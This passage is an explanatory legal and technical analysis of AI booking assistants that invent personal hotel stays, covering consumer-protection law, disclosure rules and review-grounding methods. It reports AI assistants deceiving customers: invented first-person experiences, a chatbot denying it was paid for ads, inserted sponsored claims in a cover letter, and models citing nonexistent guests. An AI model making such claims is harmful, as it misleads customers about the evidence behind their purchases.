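A binding rule on reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. Section 465.2 prohibits businesses from writing, creating, or selling a review or testimonial that "materially misrepresents, expressly or by implication" that its author exists, that the author "used or otherwise had experience with the product, service, or business", or what that experience was like.

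The hotel assistant's sentence seems to break the second part of the rule, and also the first if customers think Maya is a person. But the rule applies only if the sentence is a review or testimonial.

An AI assistant's remark in a private chat is almost certainly not a consumer review under the rule. The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation that a real or purported consumer submits and that appears on a website, or a section of one, for displaying reviews.

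A consumer testimonial is a better match. The rule defines it as an advertising or promotional message that customers are likely to believe reflects the views or experiences of a consumer who has bought, used or otherwise had experience of the product. The definition doesn't require the message to be published or to reach many people. An assistant that mentions its stay while recommending a room is promoting the room. The promotional purpose is less clear if a guest who has already paid asks what time breakfast ends and the assistant adds that it slept well in May.

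The word "consumer" is harder to apply to an AI assistant. The FTC reads it broadly to mean anyone who has bought, used or otherwise experienced the product. The test is what customers are likely to believe about the speaker, and the rule expressly includes someone who only "purportedly" gives a testimonial. A customer who believes that Maya is human will also believe that she slept in the room.

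It also does not help the hotel much if the customer assumes that Maya works there. Another section of the rule requires employees who give consumer testimonials to disclose their jobs, so an employee's account of a stay can be a consumer testimonial.

If customers know that Maya is software, the FTC's case is much weaker, because they may not think the sentence reflects any consumer's experience. The FTC changed its draft rule partly because a flat ban on testimonials by people who don't exist might have outlawed harmless uses of virtual influencers. An openly artificial character is therefore not a violation in itself. The FTC could still argue that customers take the sentence as a summary of what guests have said. It wrote that the rule covers AI-generated reviews, but it was referring to people who use AI to produce fake reviews in bulk, and it did not discuss an assistant that describes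 its own stay.

Whether the rule applies may therefore depend on who or what customers believe is speaking. A hotel that uses a human-looking persona faces the most risk under the rule. If the assistant is clearly labelled, the hotel may face risk only under Section 5.

The FTC explained that the ban on misrepresenting an experience concerns what happened when someone used the product, not simply what they thought of it. Saying "This is a lovely hotel" is therefore much safer than saying "I slept wonderfully", as long as the opinion doesn't imply that the speaker stayed there.

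### What the hotel must know, and what it could pay

A business that writes or creates a false testimonial breaks the rule even if it didn't know the testimonial was false. A business that disseminates a false testimonial about something it sells is liable only if it "knew or should have known" that the testimonial was false. The FTC hasn't explained which standard applies when a business's language model writes the testimonial. The natural reading is that the business created the testimonial, because its own system produced it. A business that didn't expect its model to invent a testimonial would argue that it only disseminated it.

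That argument wouldn't help the hotel much. The FTC expects a business that supplies the words of a testimonial to have reasonable grounds to believe they are true of the speaker. As an example, it cites its own complaint alleging that Google asked radio presenters to record scripted testimonials for a smartphone and refused to provide the phone when asked. A company that hires a presenter may have to find out whether they have used the phone, but a hotel already knows that its software has never stayed there.

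The only thing the hotel might not know is that the assistant is making such claims. An operator that wrote "describe your own stay" in the instructions certainly knows. One that gave Maya a ten-year career in travel writing should probably expect claims about trips. If the instructions contain no biography, the first invented stay may surprise the operator, but it would be in the chat logs. The FTC says it does not intend to hold a company liable merely for having no programme to check its endorsers. But it expects companies to look into warning signs, and a customer's complaint about an invented stay would be one.

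To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. A hotel could therefore break the rule and owe refunds without facing a civil penalty. After receiving a warning letter, it would find it much harder to claim it didn't know.

The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC adopted the rule. By December 2025 it had risen to $53,088, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Warns 10 Companies Comply Consumer Review Rule*. Courts decide how to count violations, and nobody knows how they would count a chatbot's conversations. If each conversation were a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 1,000 conversations would be about $53 million. Judges have to consider several statutory factors and can set a far lower penalty.

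Customers cannot sue under the rule themselves. They would have to use state consumer law or bring an ordinary claim for misrepresentation.

### Enforcement since the rule took effect

The FTC took no public enforcement action under the rule for more than a year. On 22 December 2025 it announced warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the letters as the first public enforcement step, and the law firm Benesch reads them as a shift from education to active enforcement. DLA Piper (2025) sees them as a sign that the FTC will pursue review violations directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in other investigations.

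In 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department sued Premium Home Service. Illinois joined the suit and added claims under its own consumer laws. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the government is seeking civil penalties under the rule and alleges, among other things, that the company deceived consumers about the truthfulness of its reviews. Minnesota's attorney general filed a similar case at the same time. Because the allegations concern a company's reviews, a government victory would not settle how the rule applies to a remark in a chat.

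The FTC's best-known case about AI and reviews was against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, including one that generated customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool produced "genuine-sounding reviews with minimal input", according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that the tool's only likely use was helping people deceive customers. Rytr settled, and a final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

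Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair. Ferguson objected to treating a generative AI tool as illegal because of what someone might do with it. The FTC cancelled the settlement on the same day as the warning letters. In its *Rytr Order*, the FTC found that the facts in the original complaint did not support a violation of Section 5, and that the ban brought consumers no benefit and unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first action to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had directed it to review past orders for such burdens.

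The FTC still does not tolerate invented reviews, although it set aside its order against Rytr. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the agency's promise to keep pursuing those who "use AI to violate the law". The FTC objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Rytr supplied a tool and its subscribers decided what to do with the text, whereas a hotel whose assistant tells customers about an imaginary stay is using the tool on them itself.

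### The European Union

The EU's main law on the subject is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into national law. Article 6 prohibits a business from giving false information, or deceiving the average consumer in some other way, about matters such as a product's main characteristics. The deception must be likely to make the consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

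The directive applies to private conversations. In a 2015 case about the cable company UPC in Hungary, an employee had told one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one person and the mistake was honest. A hotel therefore can't defend its assistant's claim of personal experience by arguing that only one customer received it and nobody planned it.

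As in the United States, it is debatable whether the sentence would change the average consumer's decision. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, and authorities need not prove that these affect the customer's decision. EU lawmakers added fake reviews to the blacklist in 2019, and the change has applied since May 2022. A business may not submit false consumer reviews or endorsements, commission others to submit them, or misrepresent consumer reviews to promote a product.

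The word "submit" fits a review posted on a website, but it is an awkward description of an assistant talking to a customer. A story built from real reviews may be a clearer violation than a wholly invented one, because an assistant that has seen no reviews has none to misrepresent. The recitals explaining the 2019 change give the example of publishing positive reviews and deleting negative ones. An assistant that reads fifty reviews and retells the happiest as its own holiday has arguably misrepresented them.

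An older entry on the blacklist, which forbids a trader from "falsely representing oneself as a consumer", may fit the invented stay better. The hotel is the trader, and through its assistant it claims to have been a guest. The hotel could reply that everybody knows the assistant belongs to the hotel. No court seems to have ruled on that argument.

Penalties vary by country. When national authorities act together against a widespread infringement that crosses borders, the maximum fine they can impose must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned. A booking platform's chatbot might lead to such a case, but a single hotel's is unlikely to.

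### The United Kingdom

The UK replaced its version of the EU rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair trading took effect in April 2025. The Act bans misleading statements that are likely to change the average consumer's decision. Like the EU directive, it also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

That list includes fake reviews, defined as reviews that purport to be based on a person's genuine experience but are not. An assistant's claim that "I stayed here in May and slept wonderfully" would closely match that definition if an assistant's remark can be a review. The Act defines a consumer review broadly, as a review of a product, a trader or anything else relevant to a customer's decision. But the ban covers submitting or commissioning fake reviews, so, like the EU version, it is hard to apply to conversation.

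Another provision of the Act, which fits assistants better, prohibits businesses from publishing "consumer review information" in a misleading way. That term covers information derived from reviews, which plainly includes an assistant's retelling of a guest's review. The retelling could well be misleading if it hides that the experience was a guest's or leaves out all the complaints. The hotel's best defense is probably that a private answer to one customer isn't publication.

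The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It has concentrated on fake reviews on large platforms, and in 2025 it obtained formal commitments from Google and Amazon to do more to detect and remove them.

### Japan

Since October 2023, Japan has treated hidden advertising as an improper representation under its Act against Unjustifiable Premiums and Misleading Representations. The rule applies when a business makes a statement about its own goods or services that ordinary consumers would have trouble recognising as coming from the business, even if the statement is true.

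Under that rule, the hotel's sentence may be lawful. If the assistant appears on the hotel's own website under the hotel's name, customers can see that they are reading the hotel's advertising. The result changes if the hotel has the assistant pose as an ordinary guest on a travel forum, or pays a recommendation service that looks independent to have the service's assistant tell the story. In both cases, customers would think they were hearing from somebody with nothing to sell.

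In June 2024, the Consumer Affairs Agency issued its first order under the rule, against the operator of a Tokyo clinic that discounted flu vaccinations for patients who gave it high ratings on Google Maps. The patients were real, but the clinic had influenced what they wrote, so their ratings were partly its own advertising.

Another part of the same Act prohibits businesses from presenting their goods or services as significantly better than they are. A case against a hotel over its own assistant would more likely rest on this provision. The agency can ask the hotel for reasonable grounds for its claim and can treat the claim as improper if the hotel doesn't provide them. The case would depend on whether the rooms are much noisier than the assistant's sentence implies. If guests do sleep well there, an assistant's false claim on the hotel's own site to have stayed there might break neither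 provision.

The consequences also differ. The agency can publicly order a business to stop hidden advertising, but it can't impose a surcharge for that alone. If the business exaggerates quality, the agency can usually charge it 3% of the relevant sales.

### Who answers for the sentence

The most cited decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. A page linked from the chatbot's answer stated the correct policy.

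Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

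The decision doesn't bind other courts, and an assistant's made-up stay is harder to sue over than a wrong refund policy. Moffatt could show how much the error had cost. A guest who slept badly would have to show that the assistant's story influenced the booking, and then establish a monetary value for the bad night. But the tribunal's main point, that a business is responsible for the chatbot on its site, agrees with established American policy. The FTC tells companies that they are "ultimately responsible" for what others do on their behalf, even if they hire an outside firm to promote their products. The operator is therefore the first party to hold responsible in all these legal systems.

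The model's developer faces much less legal risk, but still some. Under the Guides, advertising agencies and similar intermediaries can be liable for helping to create endorsements that they know or should know are deceptive. The FTC excludes companies that only provide production services and have no part in developing the content. A developer that rents out a general-purpose model could claim this exclusion, although its model writes the text.

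Read literally, the Consumer Review Rule could reach further, because its ban on writing or creating false testimonials applies to any business that sells products or services, not only to the one whose product the testimonial praises. After changing its mind about Rytr, the FTC seems unlikely to apply the ban that broadly to the maker of a general-purpose model. A company that builds and sells a ready-made "seasoned traveller" persona for hotels would be at greater legal risk, because it designed the false experience itself.

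Later court rulings on developers' liability for false output mostly concern defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its model could be wrong. A hotel would find it hard to use that defence, because it deploys its assistant so that customers will rely on the answers.

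A Hamburg court was stricter in September 2025, when it ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about the campaign group Campact's funding. Grok had posted the statement from its own account on X. xAI both developed and ran the chatbot, so the order doesn't show how a German court would treat a developer whose model someone else deployed.

The FTC exempts a business from part of section 465.2 when it merely hosts reviews, that is, when it provides the technology for consumers to see what other consumers have submitted. A review site can therefore collect and organise reviews and average their star ratings without becoming responsible for every fake. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly protects hosts from liability for information that users provide, as long as they act when they learn that it is illegal.

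That protection probably ends when the site's own assistant presents a guest's stay as its own. If the assistant says "I stayed here in May," the statement is the site's, even if every detail comes from a guest's review. The FTC's exemption covers only buying, disseminating and procuring false reviews or testimonials, not creating them. If the site earns a commission on bookings, the statement also looks like a promotional message. The site could therefore be liable for the assistant's statement even though it hosted the original review lawfully.

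## Telling customers that the speaker is a machine or is paid

An operator worried about liability may want to keep its assistant's stories and add a notice. Each possible notice corrects a different false belief. Suppose Maya, the assistant on a booking site, writes, "I stayed at this hotel in May and slept wonderfully," and the hotel pays the site a commission on every room.

| Notice | False belief it removes | False belief that may remain |
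|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI." | A person is speaking | Somebody stayed there and slept well |
| "This hotel pays the site that runs me." | The speaker has nothing to gain | The speaker stayed there and slept well |
| "This story is made up." | The stay took place | The recommendation is independent |
| "This comes from guests' reviews." | The assistant stayed there itself | The review is typical |

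The notice about reviews also has to be true. If the model invented the stay, saying that the description came from guests is false too.

### Why "I am an AI" is not enough

The statement "I am an AI" doesn't mention the hotel, so customers have to work out for themselves that Maya never slept there, because software has no body, and that the claim about the stay must have come from somewhere else. Someone comparing six hotels on a phone may not bother to work this out.

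Customers who do work this out still have to guess where the sentence came from. If they assume it sums up what most guests wrote, they can end up more mistaken than before.

In the earlier restaurant example, a customer who thinks one honest diner is speaking gives the restaurant a 0.62 probability of being good. Another customer knows that the speaker is an AI and takes "I loved it" to mean that most of 50 reviewers loved it. Nearly every good restaurant would have such a majority, but so would 44% of mediocre ones, which please half their visitors. This customer therefore estimates the probability at 0.69. If the assistant praises every restaurant it recommends, the correct probability is still 0.5.

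Other customers will dismiss the story altogether, and the notice works for them. Experiments with the virtual influencer Rico suggest that many people do at least part of this reasoning, since participants were less willing to buy when a character they knew to be digital praised a taste or texture. But nobody asked the participants what they thought Rico's praise was based on.

### The legal duties in December 2026

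Four laws on artificial speakers were in force at the start of December 2026. All concern who or what is speaking, and none requires a business to correct an AI assistant's claim to have stayed somewhere.

| Law | Trigger | Required notice | If the assistant is openly a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system meant to interact directly with people | Clear and distinguishable, no later than the first interaction | The law applies, but a proper notice satisfies it |
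| California's bot law | Using a bot online to mislead people about its identity and deceive them about content, in order to sell | Clear and conspicuous | No liability under this law |
| Maine's chatbot law | Using a chatbot in trade in a way that may make a reasonable consumer think it is human | Clear and conspicuous | The law doesn't apply |
| New York's synthetic performer law | An advertisement that the advertiser knows contains a computer-made human performer | Conspicuous | A robot-like figure is outside the law, but a human-looking one needs the notice |

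None of them prescribes exact wording, and only the EU sets a deadline within the conversation.

The EU rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the Omnibus did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes only one grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026. It applied to a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Those marks don't help customers reading Maya's story, because customers can't see them.

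The duty to inform customers falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A hotel that develops its own assistant is a provider. If the hotel instead uses a supplier's chatbot unchanged and under the supplier's name, the supplier is the provider.

A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that the assistant is a machine. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confine this exemption to cases that leave "almost no doubt". A human profile picture makes the exemption less likely to apply. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" doesn't count as a notice, and neither does a line in the terms and conditions. The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI when a customer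 asks or seems confused about what it is.

If a European travel agency had employed Shoko, it should have had the robot introduce itself as an AI. The Commission lists humanoid robots among the systems covered. Shoko's immobile arms would have supported an argument that it was obviously an AI, but its soft silicone skin and the presence of twelve-year-olds among the customers would have weakened that argument.

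The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings. An agent should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Disclosing whom it acts for covers part of the notice about payment, but a customer who learns that Maya acts for a booking site still doesn't know that one hotel pays the site more than another.

An EU provider that omits the notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The European Commission states that the ban on misleading consumers about a product still applies to providers that give the notice.

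California's law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if a business intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. A hotel whose model invents a stay unprompted probably lacks that intent. If the hotel plans the invented stay, it does intend to deceive people about content, but it is not liable under this section if it discloses the bot. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), a bill to amend the law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

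California has since passed a second law, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. It forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing a customer service chatbot as human (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). These businesses must also give a notice if the chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person, even if they didn't intend it to. The law covers chatbots that serve prospective customers, so it would apply to a big hotel chain's booking assistant. It will probably take effect in 2027, since most California laws start on 1 January of the year after they are signed.

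Maine doesn't require intent either. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers chatbots that converse in writing or speech, and "any other computer technology" used in the same way. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice. CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law* (2025) gives a start date in September 2025 and a maximum penalty of $1,000.

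New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that it covers a digital asset intended to give the impression of a visual or audiovisual performance by a human who is not a recognisable real person. The law therefore applies to Maya as a face in a video advertisement, but not to Maya as text or to audio advertisements. If the same face talks with customers live on the hotel's website, a court would have to decide whether that conversation is an advertisement. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

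### The seller's motive for silence

Businesses had a strong commercial reason to resist such laws. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't disclose they were machines sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation reduced purchases by almost 80%.

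The chatbot was equally competent whether or not customers knew it was a machine, but those who knew found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They were also curt with it and their calls were much shorter, so part of the loss may have come from people who never heard the whole offer.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. These customers had not asked for the call, unlike people who open a chat window on a hotel's website to get an answer. Customers who had used AI before also reacted less badly to the disclosure, and far more people have used it today. The study compared whole sales calls, so it doesn't show how disclosure changes the effect of a claim of personal experience.

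Luo and colleagues also found that later disclosure reduced sales less, but the notice is less useful to a customer who has already heard the pitch. The EU rules out this tactic by requiring disclosure no later than the first interaction.

### Whether an AI label weakens the message

A more recent experiment found no such penalty. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

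This result may differ from that of the sales calls for several reasons. Survey participants read the message because the researchers asked them to, whereas customers on the calls could hang up. The label also called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust, and attitudes toward AI may have changed in the six years between the studies.

The most important difference is that a hotel story depends on who tells it. An argument about student athletes can be good or bad regardless of who wrote it, so readers have little reason to discount it when they learn that the writer was an AI. "I slept wonderfully" is a reason to book only if the speaker slept there, so an AI label should matter more for that sentence, as it seemed to for Rico's praise of food.

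That makes the finding on policy messages a poor basis for predicting that labels won't affect experience claims. The finding is a good guide to how labels affect everything else an assistant writes, so an operator that labels Maya as an AI shouldn't expect customers to become more careful about her other arguments for the hotel.

### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

A notice about payment is useful only if customers see it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do, using a chatbot that looked much like ChatGPT. They asked people in the United States to use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. The analysis covers 179 participants, who spent about half an hour on the study.

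One group of participants received ordinary answers. A second group received answers with product recommendations worked into the text. The software picked the products at random from ten that fitted the topic. A third group received the same kind of answers, but with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner. Anyone who clicked it saw which products the chatbot had advertised and why. Half of each group talked with GPT-4o and half with the older GPT-3.5.

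In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers seem better supported.

The label didn't solve this. About half of the participants who received it (29 people) didn't notice it. With a group that small, the true share could be between about 36% and 62%. Only three or four people clicked; Tang and colleagues give both figures.

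Among people who used GPT-4o, the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements scored highest for credibility and helpfulness, followed by the one with labelled advertisements and then the one with none. Adding the label lowered the chatbot's scores on every quality in the questionnaire. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact order is uncertain. The label did seem to make people warier, and several felt tricked once they realised what the chatbot was doing.

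In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, a later article for general readers, Tang and Shin (2026) emphasise that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. The experiment didn't record purchases, so this finding relies on participants' own accounts.

The experiment with real Kindle books did record people's choices. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect on them, and labelling the sponsored books reduced that effect by only about a sixth, a drop that could be due to chance.

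About 18 people in the experiment by Tang and colleagues asked the chatbot about the advertising, far more than clicked the link. Most of them wanted it to leave the advertisements out. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid. Customers in a conversation will ask the assistant before they look for a link, so an operator has to make the assistant's answers agree with its labels. Article 50 requires a truthful answer about being an AI but has no such rule about payment, so a false denial of payment would fall under consumer law.

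One advertisement claimed personal experience on a participant's behalf. The participant wanted a cover letter for a teaching job, and the chatbot wrote in it that the applicant made classroom materials with the design tool Canva. The participant objected. A "Sponsored" link in the corner of the screen would not have corrected the claim for the school that received the letter.

### Where to put the notice

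Whether a speaker is an AI doesn't change during a conversation, so a notice at the start can cover all of it. The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. It expects reminders when customers are especially vulnerable or likely to be misled, for example when they are children, ask for health advice or use AI companions. It also recommends a permanent badge near the text box, but warns that people learn to ignore notices they see too often.

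Some statements in a conversation may be sponsored or made up while others are not, so each notice should appear beside the statement it concerns. A customer who read at the start that "some recommendations are sponsored" can't tell whether the hotel in the twentieth message is one of them. "Some stories are made up" is worse, because it makes the customer doubt the true stories without identifying the false ones.

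Half of the participants missed the label even though it was attached to every answer that contained an advertisement, so putting a label near the advertisement isn't enough. Tang and colleagues suggest highlighting the sponsored part of an answer. A notice in the sentence itself should be harder to miss, as in "This hotel pays us a commission, and its rooms face a courtyard."

A notice is harder to place in speech because a listener can't look back at it or glance at the corner of a screen. For voice assistants, the Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start and, where appropriate, reminders in longer conversations. It doesn't accept a tone or jingle on its own. California's law for large companies will require the notice in the medium the chatbot uses, so a telephone assistant will have to speak it. A robot at a travel counter can introduce itself as an AI and also wear a badge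 for people who arrive halfway through. If it describes a made-up stay, it has to say aloud, preferably beforehand, that the stay is made up.

These recommendations rest mostly on reasoning. No experiment appears to have compared notices given at the start, beside the claim, or aloud when an assistant says it has visited a hotel. Researchers in Europe could run one because the AI Act exempts systems used only for scientific research, though the usual ethical rules on deceiving participants would still apply.

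### Whether a disclaimer can cure a false statement

Suppose Maya writes, "I stayed here in May and slept wonderfully. I am an AI and have never stayed anywhere." The notice is clear and in the right place, but it contradicts the sentence before it, so the customer has to decide which to believe. The hotel could have avoided this by deleting the first sentence.

Critics of disclaimers think a business shouldn't be allowed to make a false claim and then take it back. Croke Fairchild applies this to AI-generated "customers" in advertisements, arguing that labelling the performer doesn't make a fake testimonial lawful because the endorsement itself is the violation. This position is stricter than the American rule on testimonials, which depends partly on who customers think is speaking. But the critics' worry is well founded, because the disclaimer "Results not typical" helped little in the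 FTC's tests.

Defenders can point to fiction, where a notice that the speaker is a machine doesn't contradict the story. The European Commission says an AI-generated advertisement in which mice argue about the best cheese isn't a deep fake and doesn't need a deep-fake label, because nobody will mistake it for a real event. Customers likewise know from the start that the talking suitcase's memories of Lisbon are fiction, so the operator has no claim to retract later. A suitcase that chats with customers would still need an AI notice in the EU, because they could otherwise think an employee was typing its lines.

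This defence is sound for the suitcase's adventures but weaker for its praise of the hotel. The EU has a lighter labelling duty for deep fakes in evidently artistic or fictional works. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, content that also informs needs the ordinary label, because the informative part prevails. That rule covers images, sound and video, not written chat, but the reasoning suits a travel assistant, which mixes stories with prices and opening hours.

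A disclaimer works if customers who read it stop counting the story as evidence. An operator could test this by showing one group of customers a hotel's plain description, a second group the description with the story, and a third group the description with the story and the disclaimer, then asking everyone how likely the rooms are to be quiet. If the disclaimer works, the third group's estimates will be about the same as the first group's, and the story will help sell the room only by being entertaining. If the third group's estimates are higher than the first group's, the story is still misleading customers.

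The operator therefore has little reason to attach a disclaimer to an invented stay that is meant to sound real. An openly fictional story can carry a notice and keep its charm, as long as the hotel can support whatever customers conclude from it about the room. For an ordinary recommendation, it is simpler to rewrite the sentence so that it needs no disclaimer.

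## Recommending from reviews while keeping the source

The assistant based its story about oversleeping in a room over the courtyard on only two guests' reviews. An honest version needs all the reviews and a record of who wrote what. Engineers use the term "grounding" for tying each statement a model makes to a source that supports it.

### From sixty reviews to a short answer

Suppose the hotel has 60 reviews and a customer asks what it is like to stay there. The assistant can answer in five steps:

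1. **Retrieve.** The program collects every review sentence about each subject, favourable or not. It has to search by subject, because a search for "quiet" would miss the guest who wrote about lorries at five in the morning.
2. **Count.** A model labels each guest's opinion on each aspect of the hotel, and ordinary code adds up the labels. A guest who complains about noise three times counts once.
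3. **Write.** The model receives the counts and some numbered review sentences, with an instruction to say whose experience it is reporting.
4. **Check.** A separate pass looks for the count or review behind each statement and deletes any statement that has none.
5. **Remove first-person experience.** "I slept well" has to go. So does "the pool was heaven after a long day", which implies a swimmer without using the word "I". "I found 31 reviews that mention noise" can stay, because the assistant did find them.

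At the last step, using a model to identify whose experience each sentence describes works better than a filter that bans "I". The filter would delete harmless sentences and genuine quotations but miss the line about the pool. It would also miss claims in Japanese, the language Shoko spoke, because speakers often leave out the pronoun.

Suppose the count comes out like this:

| Aspect | Guests who praised it | Guests who complained | Guests who didn't mention it |
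|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rooms | 25 | 6 | 29 |
| Breakfast hours | 7 | 11 | 42 |
| Pool | 14 | 2 | 44 |

All six guests who complained about noise had rooms facing the street. The assistant can now replace its story:

| Version | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| Review-derived claim | "When I stayed there in May, my room over the courtyard was so quiet that I overslept and nearly missed breakfast. Luckily there was still time for the pool." |
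| Attributed report | "Of the 31 guests who mentioned noise, 25 said their rooms were quiet. The other six were on the street side and heard traffic, so ask for a room over the courtyard. Breakfast is a weak point: 11 of the 18 guests who mentioned its hours thought it ended too early." |

The attributed report is more honest, and it is also more useful because the customer learns which room to book. It gives the figure as 25 out of 31 because the other 29 of the 60 guests wrote nothing about noise. On the phone, the assistant could say "most guests who mention noise", as long as the operator has defined what share counts as "most". Otherwise the model might describe six complaints out of 31 as "the odd grumble".

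### Quoting one customer

The easiest way to keep a source visible is to quote it. *Developing a Conversational Recommendation System for Navigating Limited Options* (Bursztyn, Healey and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that helps people choose among restaurants within walking distance. In the paper's example, a user looks at a seafood and steak restaurant and says that steak doesn't seem to be its speciality. A language model turns this complaint into a preference for a place that specialises in steak, and the program searches other restaurants' reviews for a sentence that fits.

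It then suggests a steakhouse and adds, "Here's what a previous customer wrote." That customer's steak came "cooked medium rare, exactly to my specifications". The word "my" stays inside the quotation, so it clearly refers to the customer and not the assistant.

However, the program discards any review sentence that scores below 0.85 on a measure of joy, then picks the remaining sentence closest to the user's preference. Every quotation is therefore genuine praise, but even a bad restaurant usually has some praise in its reviews. Bursztyn and colleagues planned to use negative sentences later to rule out restaurants, but not to show customers the complaints.

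A real quotation can also be irrelevant. When one participant said there weren't many vegetarian options, the program answered with a review praising another restaurant's fresh vegetables, but a steakhouse can serve excellent fresh vegetables and have no vegetarian main course.

Sixteen people made two searches with the program and two with a plainer version that accepted only fixed commands. Twelve preferred the program with quotations, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if people had no real preference. The program also gave a recommendation backed by a quotation in only four of its 32 searches, so at least twelve participants never received one. The study shows that such a program can work, but it does not show that quotations persuade people.

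### Answering from several guests

A customer can't tell from one quotation that guests disagree. In *What do others think?*, Zhao, Gella and colleagues (2023) collected 19,696 conversations for training and testing assistants that report disagreement. They work on task-oriented dialogue, in which a system helps with a job such as booking a room. In each conversation, the customer asks something that only other customers can answer, such as whether the wifi is reliable. The assistant can draw on ten reviews of each hotel or restaurant.

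The program first detects that the question calls for opinions, then identifies the hotel, selects the relevant review sentences and writes a reply. To report the balance of opinion, an assistant needs all the relevant sentences, not just the best few results that would be enough for a search engine. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the program keep every sentence whose relevance score passed a threshold.

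They measured the selection with an F-score, which is high only if the program finds most of the relevant sentences and few irrelevant ones. The best model scored 90% on topics from its training data and 74% on new ones. The lower figure is more realistic for a hotel, since customers ask about things nobody planned for.

Writing the reply was harder. Crowdworkers rated how accurately replies to 240 questions conveyed the mix of opinions. The best model's replies scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.50 for replies written by people.

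In one example, a customer asked whether a hotel called Cityroomz had strong water pressure, and all five relevant reviews were negative. The language model GPT-2 generated the answer that "some guests found the water pressure to be very good", and the output of another model, BART, said that one person had had a good experience. Both answers cited satisfied guests who did not exist, which shows that an attributed report can be as fictitious as a first-person one.

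Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by labelling each review sentence as positive or negative before the model generated its reply. With the labels, BART's reply included only complaints about the showers, and the model's average accuracy score rose from 3.56 to 3.80.

The eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge used the same data for a contest in 2023. Kim, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Oriented Conversational Modeling with Subjective Knowledge Track in DSTC11*, report that 14 teams submitted 48 entries. In one of their model answers, the assistant says that some customers complained of slow wifi, then adds, "But one said it is fast."

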